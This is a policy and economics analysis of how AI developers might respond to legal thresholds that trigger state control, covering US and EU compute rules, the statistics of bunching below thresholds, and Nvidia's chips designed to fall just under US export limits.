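# How AI firms could pre-empt or avoid triggers for state control

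## What a state-control trigger is and how firms can respond

A state-control trigger is a rule that gives a government power over a company developing artificial intelligence, or obliges the government to consider taking such power, once a stated condition holds. The condition is usually a numerical threshold. A company might come under the rule when it uses more than a certain amount of computing to train one model, when the model passes a test of some dangerous skill, or when the company's sales exceed a set sum. Governments worry that the most capable AI systems could help someone build a weapon, carry out cyberattacks or escape their developer's control. Nobody knows which company will build such a system or when, and a trigger lets lawmakers decide beforehand what the state may do when that happens.

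A state-control trigger also shows companies the threshold for state control. A firm that wants to keep its independence can stay just below the threshold, press lawmakers to change it, reorganise so that the rule no longer applies, or become so useful that no government would risk taking it over. Firms have long responded in these ways to taxes, banking rules and export controls. States have also long expropriated, or taken, private property, and companies have learned from that history.

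### The three parts of a trigger

A trigger consists of a metric, a level and a power. The metric is what the rule measures. For AI this is usually training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), but it can also be test results, revenue or research spending. The level is the value of the metric at which the rule begins to apply. Recent US bills set it at 10^26 FLOP, which 100,000 chips would take about twelve days to perform if each sustained 10^15 operations a second. The power is what the state may or must do once a firm passes the level.

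A state-control trigger lets the government use a power P when a measure m exceeds a threshold T. A firm can lower m, or lower only its recorded value. It can also lobby for a higher T, make P harder to use, or ask a court to strike P down.

Two drafting details matter almost as much. P may follow automatically from the number, or it may also require an official's finding. The rule may measure m for one model, one company, or a company together with everything it controls.

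### The steps from reporting to ownership

State control comes in degrees, and ownership is the far end. Researchers in AI governance use "soft nationalization" for the gradual version, in which a government gains control through contracts, orders, vetoes or stakes and leaves the firm in private hands. The steps run roughly as follows:

1. Reporting duties: the firm tells the state what it is training and what has gone wrong.
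2. Mandatory testing: officials or licensed auditors examine the model, and the firm has to let them.
3. A block on release: the state can stop the firm from offering a model, or from using it internally.
4. Compelled supply: the firm must serve the state ahead of other customers, or on terms it would otherwise refuse.
5. Equity stakes: the state becomes a part-owner.
6. Ownership: the state holds the company, or at least its models, and decides what happens to them.

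Governments need not take these in order. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a June 2026 commentary in The Cairo Review, recounts that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the Defense Production Act only to demand reports. That 1950 law is best known for letting the government make companies fill its orders first. The Trump administration has taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel, and the president has shown interest in stakes in AI laboratories.

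The Cairo Review expects Washington to move from visibility to conditional permission and then to "operational integration", in which laboratories run classified projects and give the state priority. Full nationalization would become a serious option only if those measures failed or a crisis struck. A takeover would raise questions of compensation, liability, antitrust and constitutional law all at once, and a government could not easily absorb the leading laboratories' cloud contracts, chip purchases and energy deals. The state would also gain less from ownership than it might seem, because it can order laboratories to secure their models and give defence first call on them while shareholders keep the chatbot business.

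How well this forecast holds depends on how alarmed officials become. If a government believed that a system better than people at nearly everything was months away, it might well act first and settle compensation and antitrust issues later.

### The nearest written examples

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, on 29 September 2025. It would cover any system trained with more than 10^26 operations. The developer would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over, on request, its code, its training data and the model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training. Nobody could deploy such a system without complying, and a violation would carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day. These provisions alone make the bill an ordinary trigger that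 reaches the third step, a block on release.

The bill handles nationalization differently, by requiring the programme to develop options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", in case artificial superintelligence "seems likely to arise". It defines superintelligence as AI that can work autonomously for long stretches towards broad goals, matches or exceeds people in most domains, and may be able to modify itself in ways that could defeat human control. The bill sets no numerical threshold for any of these traits, so an official would have to judge whether superintelligence is likely. The options would go to Congress as proposals. The Cairo Review, which attributes the same wording to a draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn, treats it as an early sign of contingency planning, which seems about right.

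**H.R. 9925.** The House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is far more detailed. Its lead sponsors are the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. It also starts at 10^26 operations, and it adds any later fine-tuning or other substantial training to the count. Two size tiers then bring further duties, both measured over the previous 36 months and together with affiliates:

- A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending. It must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and pay for a yearly audit.
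- A "very large" developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending. As Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains, it must also retain a licensed verification organization with access to its unredacted records at any time.

A firm must meet both conditions to enter a tier, so a laboratory that spent $10 billion and sold almost nothing would fall into neither tier. The sponsors' June draft used a single threshold of $500 million in annual revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

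The bill mostly sets obligations by operations and dollar amounts, although Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, described it as setting them by what a system can do. A model's capabilities are decisive in section 8, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A risk is catastrophic if the model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape from control.

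This emergency power would apply to every developer above 10^26 operations, whatever its revenue. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and courts could do little until the order became final. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it by making a new finding. Orders would bind affiliates and successors and, unless they provided otherwise, would cover modified versions of the model and new models trained in substantial part on its outputs. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violator could go to prison for up to ten years.

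Even so, the Secretary could only stop a model, not run it. Section 8 gives the department no right to take the weights, direct the staff or use the model itself. The FRONTIER Act would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A company that feared improvised federal control might accept a good deal of paperwork in return for that limit.

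California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It uses a threshold of 10^26 operations to define frontier developers and one of $500 million in annual revenue to define large ones. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, and all frontier developers must report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's April 2026 note, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. Trahan's office lists Illinois's SB 315 with these two as a closely related statute. The office's summary says the federal bill would displace such laws on risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. These duties belong to the first step and part of the second. They give a state government information about a developer and penalties to enforce the duties, but leave the developer in charge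 of its models.

**The EU threshold.** The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP, above which a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" and its provider must notify the European Commission. Unless the provider successfully argues that its model is an exception, it must test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025. The Commission can fine a provider and, where necessary, require it to restrict a model on the European market or withdraw it. Of the rules in force discussed here, this one is the closest to a trigger for blocking a release, but passing 10^25 FLOP does not itself block anything, and the Commission gains no right to operate the model or own the firm.

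### The position in December 2026

No known law in force transfers control of an AI developer to a government when a model reaches a set level of capability. The two federal bills would not do so either. Neither has become law, and both will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027.

The FRONTIER Act is more likely to be revived. It was referred to two House committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 1 December Trahan was reworking it and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would override only less strict state laws and would add audits of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build their successors. Democrats won both chambers in November, and the roundup also notes that a business leaders' group wants the government to have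 authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. A stronger third step is therefore plausible in 2027, though none of these proposals amounts to state ownership.

The White House has so far preferred voluntary arrangements. Its June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, includes a section on the secure deployment of frontier models. According to The Cairo Review, the order rejects licensing and offers developers a voluntary way to give the government 30 days of access before release.

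In October 2026 the president set up a task force on AI called the Super Intelligence Force (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The force adopted its charter on 15 October (Gold, *White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026), which started a 120-day period, ending about 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). It also agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability", a phrase that could cover almost anything. Nobody discussed new laws or rules at the first meeting, according to Stan, citing Bloomberg.

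The force's other work is modest compared with state control. On 3 December its members met six companies that had signed a White House accord on AI safety. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to aim for a board committee to review their compliance by 31 January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* covers a separate Justice Department task force, which coordinates investigations and prosecutions involving AI.

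A firm that tracked only the numerical thresholds in these texts would still miss some of its exposure. In June 2026 the US government directed a temporary restriction on access to Fable 5, a public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, because of a reported way to bypass its safeguards. According to the Cairo Review, officials, laboratories and cloud providers improvised the decision process. No one had to show that the model had passed a published threshold. The same commentary argues that Beijing has little need for formal seizure, because it can already steer companies through model registration, procurement, the allocation of computing power and party channels. Both states can act at their discretion, without a written threshold that a firm could stay below.

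When a trigger is a written threshold, firms' possible responses target different parts of the rule. The FRONTIER Act anticipates some of these responses.

| Response | What the firm does | What it acts on | What the current texts provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the metric | Trains with fewer operations, or scores lower on a test | The measured quantity | The FRONTIER Act adds later fine-tuning to the compute total |
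| Change the rule | Lobbies for a higher level, another metric or vaguer wording | The metric or the level | Officials could raise the FRONTIER Act's thresholds by regulation, but not lower them |
| Change the legal entity or its location | Divides the work among companies, or moves it abroad | Whom the rule covers | The FRONTIER Act's size tiers include affiliates, and its emergency orders bind successors |
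| Raise the cost of seizure | Makes the state depend on the firm's cooperation, or gives it a stake | The state's willingness to use its power | The Cairo Review expects commercial ties and legal problems to discourage a direct takeover |
| Act earlier | Grows or releases models before the rule applies | The timing | Large developers would have at least a year from enactment to publish the FRONTIER Act's safety framework |
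| Litigate | Asks a court to suspend or annul the rule or order | The legality of the power | The FRONTIER Act bars challenges to a provisional order until a final one follows, except on constitutional grounds |

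## How bunching reveals firms that stop short of a threshold

Companies that stay just under a threshold on purpose rarely say so, but economists can often detect them by counting firms on either side of it. If no rule begins at €6 million in annual revenue, a country should have about as many firms at €5.9 million as at €6.1 million. If a burdensome rule begins there, some firms that would have landed just above the threshold will stop just below it, and the two counts will differ sharply. Economists call this concentration on the favourable side of a threshold "bunching". Its size helps them estimate how strongly firms respond to a rule and how much firms would give up to avoid it.

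A firm can get below a threshold through a real response, which changes what it does, such as hiring fewer people, selling less or training a smaller model. It can also use a reporting response, which changes only what it records. Suppose a government sets a training-compute trigger because it fears very large models. A developer that trains a smaller model reduces that danger, but one that trains a large model and under-reports the compute does not. The two developers look identical on a chart of reported figures, so researchers need other evidence to tell them apart.

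### Measuring the excess and the gap

Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, developed what became the standard method for thresholds that raise a person's whole tax bill. They had Pakistan's income tax records, about a million returns a year. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Sort the people or firms into narrow bins by the measured quantity and count each bin. Kleven and Waseem used bins 100 rupees wide.
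2. Set aside the bins around the threshold where the counts look disturbed, and fit a smooth curve to the rest. The curve's path across the set-aside range is the counterfactual, an estimate of what the counts would have been without the threshold.
3. Subtract one from the other. Below the threshold, the observed count minus the counterfactual gives the excess mass. Above it, the counterfactual minus the observed count gives the missing mass.
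4. Move the upper edge of the set-aside range until the excess equals the missing mass. Everyone who bunches has come down from above, so the two should match unless some people have dropped out altogether.
5. Redraw the errors at random many times and repeat the estimate, to see how much it varies by chance.

The estimate of bunching depends heavily on the fitted curve, and researchers usually try several. Round numbers also distort the estimate. Almost 60% of the self-employed people in the Pakistani records reported incomes in whole thousands of rupees, and the tax thresholds were themselves round numbers, so part of any pile-up at a threshold had nothing to do with tax. Kleven and Waseem estimated that part from the pile-ups at round numbers that were not thresholds, and subtracted it.

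A harder problem arises when growing firms face the same threshold every year. A firm that holds back this year starts next year from a smaller base, so the rule can reduce the number of firms far above the threshold as well as just above it. The curve is then based partly on distorted data, so the method understates the effect.

Changing the rule is a useful check on whether a threshold causes bunching. When Pakistan reformed its schedule for wage earners in 2008, the bunching below a threshold and the gap above it both disappeared where the reform removed that threshold.

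### Kinks, notches and the range to avoid

A threshold is a kink if crossing it raises the burden only on each further unit. Ordinary income tax brackets create kinks, because the higher rate applies only to income above the threshold. At a notch, the total burden jumps, so going slightly over causes a large loss. The FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10^26 operations would be a notch, because a developer that crossed it would bring the whole model under the Commerce Secretary's emergency power, not just the operations above the threshold.

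Saez (2010), in *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, used bunching at kinks to measure how far reported income responds to tax. For a small kink, Alosa (2025), in *Bunching Techniques to Identify Threshold Effects*, gives the formula as:

e = (Δz / T) ÷ (Δr / (1 − r))

Here T is the income at the kink, r is the tax rate on an extra unit of income below T, and Δr is the rise in that rate at T. Δz is the cut in income made by the marginal buncher, the person who would have earned the most without the kink, of everyone who ends up at T. The elasticity, e, is the percentage change in income when the share people keep of an extra unit of income changes by 1%.

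Researchers can't observe Δz directly, because it depends on what someone would have earned under a different law. They infer it from the excess mass B, using B ≈ h × Δz, where h is the counterfactual number of people per unit of income at T. If the tax rate rises from 20% to 30% at $100,000, the counterfactual has 40 people per $1,000 of income there, and the excess mass is 100 people, then Δz is about $2,500, or 2.5% of T. The share of each extra dollar that people keep falls from 80% to 70%, a drop of 12.5%, so the elasticity is about 2.5% / 12.5% = 0.2.

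Saez found clear bunching in US tax returns at the first kink of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low earners, but only among the self-employed. A simple model of tax evasion can account for that pattern, so one of the founding results of this literature may well reflect changes in what people reported rather than in what they earned. He also found bunching at the income where tax liability starts, but none at any other kink.

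Notches need a different equation. Kleven and Waseem, whose paper appeared in its final form in 2013, start from a marginal buncher who gains exactly as much by stopping at T as by moving to the best point above it. Writing x for Δz / T, their condition is:

[1 / (1 + x)] × [1 + (F / T) / (1 − r)] − [1 / (1 + 1/e)] × [1 / (1 + x)]^(1 + 1/e) − [1 / (1 + e)] × [1 − Δr / (1 − r)]^(1 + e) = 0

F is a fixed charge owed by anyone who crosses T. In this equation r is the tax rate on all income below the notch, and Δr is the increase that applies to the whole income of anyone above it. T, Δz and e mean the same as before. Either F or Δr can be zero. The researcher measures x from the excess mass, takes the other quantities from the tax code, and solves for e by computer. The equation assumes that people differ only in earning ability and that e is the same at every income, though Kleven and Waseem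 go on to relax the assumption of a single elasticity.

If people hardly respond to tax rates at all, so that e approaches zero, the condition shrinks to:

Δz = (F + Δr × T) / (1 − r − Δr)

The dominated range is the stretch of income just above a notch where no informed person should choose to be. Suppose the tax on all income rises from 10% to 12.5% at 300,000 rupees. Someone who earns 305,000 keeps 266,875, while someone who earns 300,000 keeps 270,000 and works less. The dominated range runs up to about 308,600 rupees, but most people would drop to the threshold from incomes above that range too. With an elasticity of only 0.2, the model predicts that everyone who would otherwise have earned between 300,000 and about 338,000 stops at 300,000. Kleven and Waseem found large, sharp bunching, yet estimated elasticities of about 0.1 to 0.3 for the self-employed and smaller ones for wage earners.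 A notch can therefore change people's earnings substantially even when they are not very sensitive to tax.

**People who stay in the dominated range.** The range is never empty. About 90% of the Pakistani wage earners in it, and 50% to 80% of the self-employed, stayed there and lost money. Kleven and Waseem attribute much of this to people misunderstanding or overlooking the tax schedule. Using the share who stayed, they estimated that without such obstacles bunching would have been about ten times larger among wage earners and two to five times larger among the self-employed.

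A kink leaves no dominated range, so it allows no such correction. If few people bunch at a kink, they may hardly care about the tax, or they may care but be unable to adjust easily. Alosa adds that even a smooth counterfactual is compatible with more than one size of response. An AI developer with a legal department is unlikely to overlook a notch, but it may have signed contracts for chips and power years before the notch existed, and those contracts could keep it above the threshold just as effectively.

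### What firms have done at real thresholds

Many French labour laws start to apply when a firm has 50 employees. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) combines data on all French firms from 1995 to 2007 with an economic model of how large firms would grow without those laws. It finds that the laws cost firms the same as a 2.3% tax on labour. The journal version puts the loss to the economy at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if real wages could adjust freely, so well over half of the estimated loss depends on an assumption about wages.

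These figures are based on the assumption that a firm missing from the data at 52 employees really did not hire. They include no separate estimate for firms that had 52 workers but declared 49. A government choosing a trigger metric can at least check headcount fairly easily on site.

**Spain's large-taxpayer threshold.** Spanish firms that report more than €6 million in revenue owe no extra tax, but a Large Taxpayers Unit monitors them more closely. *Under the Radar* (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, 2018) found that firms still bunch below the threshold, and more strongly in sectors where transactions leave a longer paper trail. Closer monitoring is more effective where there are invoices to compare, so firms in those sectors have more reason to avoid it.

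An earlier draft by Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez estimated that the marginal firm cut its reported revenue by up to 7.5%, or nearly half a million euros. The draft also found that revenue growth slowed as firms approached €6 million, and found suggestive evidence that firms below the threshold misreported their material and labour costs. Most of this suggests that firms changed what they reported, although growth could also have slowed because some firms turned away business. The Spanish case is close to the lower steps of state control because firms were avoiding inspection, and it suggests that being watched is enough of a burden to cause bunching.

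Another Pakistani tax makes it easier to separate real changes in output from evasion. Companies there pay either a tax on profit or a tax on turnover, whichever is higher, which creates a kink at the profit rate where the two bills are equal. With a profit tax of 35% and a turnover tax of 0.5%, the kink lies at profits of 1.43% of turnover. *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment* reports sharp bunching there, and when the turnover tax doubled in 2010, the cluster moved with the kink to 2.86%. Smaller new companies, whose profit tax was 20%, clustered at 2.5% before the change. Below the kink, companies gain nothing by inventing costs, because the turnover tax ignores costs, but the reward for producing more is almost the same on both sides. Real changes in output could therefore explain only a tiny cluster. The cluster was large, so most of it must have come from evasion.

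**China's research-spending notches.** China gave substantial tax cuts to firms whose research and development (R&D) spending exceeded a set share of their sales, so firms had a reason to cross the threshold rather than stop short of it. The required share varied with a firm's sales, according to a short summary by Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), who used a large corporate tax reform in 2008 to identify how firms responded. Some firms relabelled administrative expenses as R&D. The full study, *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021), estimates that relabelling made up 24.2% of reported R&D.

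That percentage is a share of all reported R&D, not of the increase that the policy caused. If firms had little reason to relabel before the tax cut, the relabelled share of the increase must be higher. The rest of the increase was real R&D, and the study estimated that doubling R&D would raise a firm's productivity by 9%. The FRONTIER Act's size tiers also count research spending, but they would give firms a reason to under-report it. A developer approaching $10 billion in AI development spending could gain by classifying some of it as another kind of expense.

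In the United States, several disclosure and governance rules apply once a listed company's public float passes a threshold. Public float is the market value of the shares that outside investors hold. *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2022) found significant bunching around several of these thresholds and estimated the total cost of compliance at 4.1% of the median firm's market value. A later account from Columbia Business School puts the total at 4.3%, and the cost near particular thresholds at between 1.2% and 1.8%. These costs explain only a small part of the fall in the number of US public companies, from more than 8,000 in the 1990s to about 4,000.

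To estimate the cost of regulation from bunching, Ewens and colleagues needed to know how much avoidance costs a firm. *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) describes their model, in which a firm weighs the regulatory burden against the harm of distorting its capital structure, the mix of shares and debt that finances it. Avoidance in that model really changes who owns and finances the company, but it need not change what the company makes. An AI developer could do something similar if a trigger measured market value or outside ownership.

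*Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach* reaches a more sceptical conclusion about one of these thresholds, a public float of $75 million. It finds no detectable bunching from 1993 to 2002, modest bunching after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act tightened accounting rules in 2002, and almost none from 2010 to 2015. The paper presents this limited bunching as a reason to doubt that the rules are very burdensome. It also notes that a firm's cost of managing its float is unobservable, so the amount of bunching alone cannot measure the cost of compliance.

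The warning seems right, and it matters for AI. Public float moves with the share price, which managers do not control, so a costly rule might still produce little bunching. But a developer decides how long a training run lasts and could stop at 9.9 × 10^25 operations, so even a fairly mild rule might produce a lot of bunching.

### A takeover notch

The arithmetic of notches also applies to a trigger for state control. Suppose a developer is worth v per unit of scale to its owners and plans to reach scale s. Above the threshold T, the owners expect to lose a share L of the developer's value, equal to the probability of a takeover multiplied by the share they would lose in one. A 50% chance of losing 60% makes L equal to 30%, and a 90% chance of losing 90% makes it 81%.

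If the developer stops at T, its owners have vT. If it goes ahead, they can expect (1 − L) × vs. Going ahead pays only when:

s > T / (1 − L)

With an expected loss (L) of 30%, a firm stays at T unless its planned scale exceeds T/0.7, or 1.43T. With an expected loss of 81%, the cut-off rises to about 5.3T. For a threshold of 10^26 operations, the cut-offs are 1.43 × 10^26 and 5.3 × 10^26. The range between T and the cut-off is Kleven and Waseem's dominated range again, with no tax below the notch and a "tax" of L above it. A trigger whose burdens grew gradually with scale would not create such a range.

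How long a developer would stay at the threshold depends on how fast its planned compute grows. If each generation of models needed three times the compute of the last, an expected loss of 30% would keep a developer at T for at most one generation, and an expected loss of 81% could keep it there for two. After that, crossing would be worth the risk of losing the company.

The example leaves out a good deal, and some of the omissions change the answer a lot.

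Value probably does not rise in proportion to scale. If it rose with the square root of scale, so that four times the compute doubled the value, the cut-off would be T / (1 − L)². With an expected loss of 30%, every firm planning a run between T and about 2T would then stop at T. With a loss of 81%, that range would extend to about 28T. Training costs raise the cut-off further, because a firm that stops at T also saves the extra cost of the larger run.

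Competition weakens the incentive to stop at the threshold. Suppose that owners who stop at T lose a share c of their value because customers leave for a rival that kept going. The condition becomes s > (1 − c) × T / (1 − L). With L at 30% and c at 20%, the cut-off falls to 1.14T, and once c reaches 30%, no firm has a reason to stop. Intervention below the threshold also weakens the incentive, because a developer that expects orders like the Fable 5 restriction at any size gains less by staying small.

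The example also holds L fixed. L would be lower if the firm were compensated or the state never used its powers, while founders who cared more about control than money would act as if L were higher. L might also fall with scale if a larger company were harder to seize. The developer in the example has only one way to grow, but a real one could stop at T on the measured quantity and keep improving its systems in ways the rule did not count.

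### Too few developers for a histogram

There are too few frontier AI models for the standard method to show whether they gather below 10^26 operations. Kleven and Waseem had a million tax returns a year, and even the Pakistani company-tax study had 24,290 yearly observations of firms. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and each trains few models of that size in a year.

A small number of models just below a threshold is weak evidence that developers are avoiding it. Suppose ten models have training compute scattered at random, on a logarithmic scale, between 10^25 and 10^27 operations, and no developer is trying to avoid a threshold at 10^26. The chance that at least one model lands between 0.8 × 10^26 and 10^26 is about 39%. The chance is 8% for at least two models and 1% for at least three. A single model just under the threshold is therefore almost no evidence of avoidance.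 Three would look suspicious, but they would not show how far any developer had cut back. Outsiders also have to estimate most developers' training compute, and an error of 20% could move a model into or out of that range.

More data would not solve all of the method's problems. It assumes that the counts would be smooth without the threshold, but training runs cluster at sizes that depend on when a new data centre opens or a new generation of chips arrives. It also assumes that each firm chooses independently, but frontier developers watch one another closely. Some developers might choose 10^26 simply because it is a round number. California's SB 53 and both federal bills also use that number, so it would be hard to tell which rule a developer was avoiding. Any bunching today would also be a response to reporting and safety duties, which are a much smaller burden on a firm than state control.

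Investigators would instead need evidence about individual firms, ideally a record of what a developer planned before it knew about the rule. Bunching studies infer the marginal firm's cutback from thousands of others, but a training plan, a chip order or a power contract could show one company's cutback directly. If a developer had planned a run of 3 × 10^26 operations and, with the chips already installed, trained at 9 × 10^25 after a bill passed, that would be far more persuasive than any bunching chart. Plans can also change for other reasons, such as a failed run or a more efficient training method, so an investigator would need the engineers' messages as well as the compute totals.

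Changes in the rule offer a second source of evidence. If lawmakers moved the threshold and the size of new models moved with it, coincidence would be a poor explanation, as it was when the cluster of Pakistani companies followed the kink from 1.43% to 2.86%. Alosa describes a related design that uses a group outside the rule, or the years before the rule began, as the counterfactual. For AI, this could mean comparing developers in the rule's jurisdiction with developers elsewhere. There are too few companies for a statistical test, so this would be a comparison of cases, and export controls or a chip shortage could easily affect only one of the two groups.

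To separate real responses from changes in reporting, an investigator would want two independent measures of the same thing. Kleven and Waseem compared the taxable income of Pakistani wage earners with the wages their employers reported, and concluded that about two-thirds of the wage earners' response was real. For a training run, an investigator could compare the number of operations the developer declared with electricity use, cloud bills and chip logs. If all of these measures fell together, the developer probably did train a smaller model, but probably not if only the declared figure fell.

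Engineering choices that make sense only because of a legal limit can also reveal avoidance. A developer might stop a training run just short of the threshold while the model was still improving at little extra cost, or split one job between two subsidiaries that share a data centre. Chip designers have already left evidence of this kind by building AI chips to fall just under US export limits.

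## AI chips designed to fall just under export limits

Nvidia, the American company whose chips train most of the leading AI models, has built at least four products to fit US limits on sales to China: the A800, the H800, the H20 and the RTX 4090D. Each was a slower version of a chip Nvidia already sold elsewhere. The limits and the chips' specifications are public, so anyone can see how far below each limit Nvidia went and which features it kept.

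### The limits of October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports, sets the limits. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to export a chip to China if the chip reached both of two levels, and the bureau would normally refuse the licence.

- **Chip-to-chip bandwidth of 600 gigabytes a second.** This is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, added up over all its connections in both directions and leaving out ordinary memory. Developers train a large model on thousands of chips that constantly swap results, so slow connections leave processors waiting.
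- **Processing performance of 4,800.** The bureau multiplied a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip can do more operations a second on shorter numbers, and the multiplication puts both kinds of work on one scale. The rule's own example is 300 trillion operations at 16 bits, or 600 trillion at 8 bits. Either comes to 4,800.

The rule did not apply to a chip if it stayed below either limit. Nvidia's A100 had a processing score of 4,992 and exchanged data with other Nvidia chips at 600 gigabytes a second. The A800 had the same score but a data rate of 400. The newer H100 had a score of about 15,800 and a rate of 900, and the H800 kept that score but reduced the rate to 400. The connection to the host computer also counted towards the data-rate limit, which brought the totals to roughly 464 for the A800 and 528 for the H800.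 The rule covered chips "programmable to have" the higher rate, so a software lock that buyers could undo would not have been enough.

Nvidia had some warning of the published limits, which took effect on 21 October 2022. In a filing of 31 August, it disclosed that the government had just imposed a licence requirement on the A100, the H100 and any future chip that roughly matched the A100 on both measures. Nvidia confirmed the A800 on 7 November and said production had started in the third quarter, before the bureau published the rule.

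### The revised limits of October 2023

The bureau changed the test on 17 October 2023 after learning that chips outside the original limits could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The revision removed the bandwidth test, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023). The processing test, renamed total processing performance (TPP), kept its threshold of 4,800 and now applied on its own. The A800 and H800 both exceeded that threshold.

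The revision also added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's die in square millimetres. The die is the piece of silicon that holds the chip's circuits, and only the area of circuits made with advanced transistors counts. Without this measure, a buyer could have replaced one restricted chip with several small ones that together did the same work.

For chips intended for data centres, the two measures created three bands:

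- An exporter needed a licence if TPP was 4,800 or more, or if TPP was at least 1,600 and density at least 5.92.
- With density below 5.92, an exporter could sell to China after notifying the bureau and waiting 25 days for any objection. This band covered TPP from 2,400 to 4,800 with density of at least 1.6, and TPP from 1,600 to 4,800 with density of at least 3.2.
- Below those levels, neither requirement applied.

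The middle band let the bureau examine chips that technically complied with the limits. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes this band as a "gray zone" for chips that might still "contravene the original intention of the rule".

Nvidia designed the H20 to fall below even the middle band. Its TPP is 2,368, 1.3% under 2,400, and its density is about 2.9. At that TPP, a density below 3.2 requires a die larger than 740 square millimetres, so Nvidia had to use a very large piece of silicon for a modest amount of processing. The bureau had stopped testing bandwidth, so Nvidia had no reason to keep cutting it, and the H20 exchanges data at 900 gigabytes a second, the same rate as the H100.

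The RTX 4090D is a graphics card for games. The revised rule exempted chips not designed or marketed for data centres if their TPP was below 4,800. The ordinary RTX 4090 has a TPP of about 5,280. Nvidia gave the 4090D roughly 11% fewer processing cores, which lowered its TPP to about 4,710, or 2% under the limit. Exporters could still have sent the ordinary card to China through the notification procedure, but the redesign let them avoid a 25-day wait and the risk of an objection.

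| Chip | Limit it had to stay below | The chip's value | Value of the chip it replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 600 GB/s chip-to-chip bandwidth | 400 GB/s | 600 GB/s (A100) |
| H800 | 600 GB/s chip-to-chip bandwidth | 400 GB/s | 900 GB/s (H100) |
| H20 | TPP of 2,400 | 2,368 | about 15,800 (H100) |
| H20 | Performance density of 3.2 | about 2.9 | about 19 (H100) |
| RTX 4090D | TPP of 4,800, outside data centres | about 4,710 | about 5,280 (RTX 4090) |

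The TPP figures are calculated from Nvidia's advertised peak speeds, the method the bureau told exporters to use. The bandwidth figures cover only the links between Nvidia's own chips.

### What buyers lost, and for how long

The A800 had a third less bandwidth between chips than the A100, and the H800 had less than half that of the H100. Neither lost any processing speed that mattered much for AI. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing blocks on each chip to manage communication. Some of that work would have been necessary with H100s too, so the slower links tied up at most about 15% of the processing blocks. That figure doesn't include the engineers' time.

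The H20 gave up much more training performance, with only about 15% of the H100's peak processing speed. But it was a good chip for running finished models. A model produces its answer piece by piece, at a speed that depends heavily on how fast the chip can read its memory. The H20 reads memory at 4 terabytes a second, compared with 3.35 for the standard H100.

All four designs were real responses, since buyers did receive slower hardware. How much slower depended on what they wanted it for.

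Nvidia sold the A800 for just under a year and the H800, which it introduced in March 2023, for about seven months. The revised rule was due to take effect on 17 November 2023, but Nvidia disclosed in a filing that the government had applied it to the company's data-centre chips on 23 October. In the rule, the bureau had objected to long notice periods because buyers in China could use them to stockpile chips.

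Nvidia began selling the H20 in early 2024. On 9 April 2025 the government told the company that it now needed a licence to export the chip. In a filing six days later, Nvidia said the requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its chip-to-chip bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government's stated worry was that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The 2022 rule let the Bureau of Industry and Security impose a licence requirement for such uses by notifying a company individually, so it could restrict the H20 without changing the published limits. The government never restricted the RTX 4090D, which Nvidia replaced with a newer model in January 2025, after about a year on sale.

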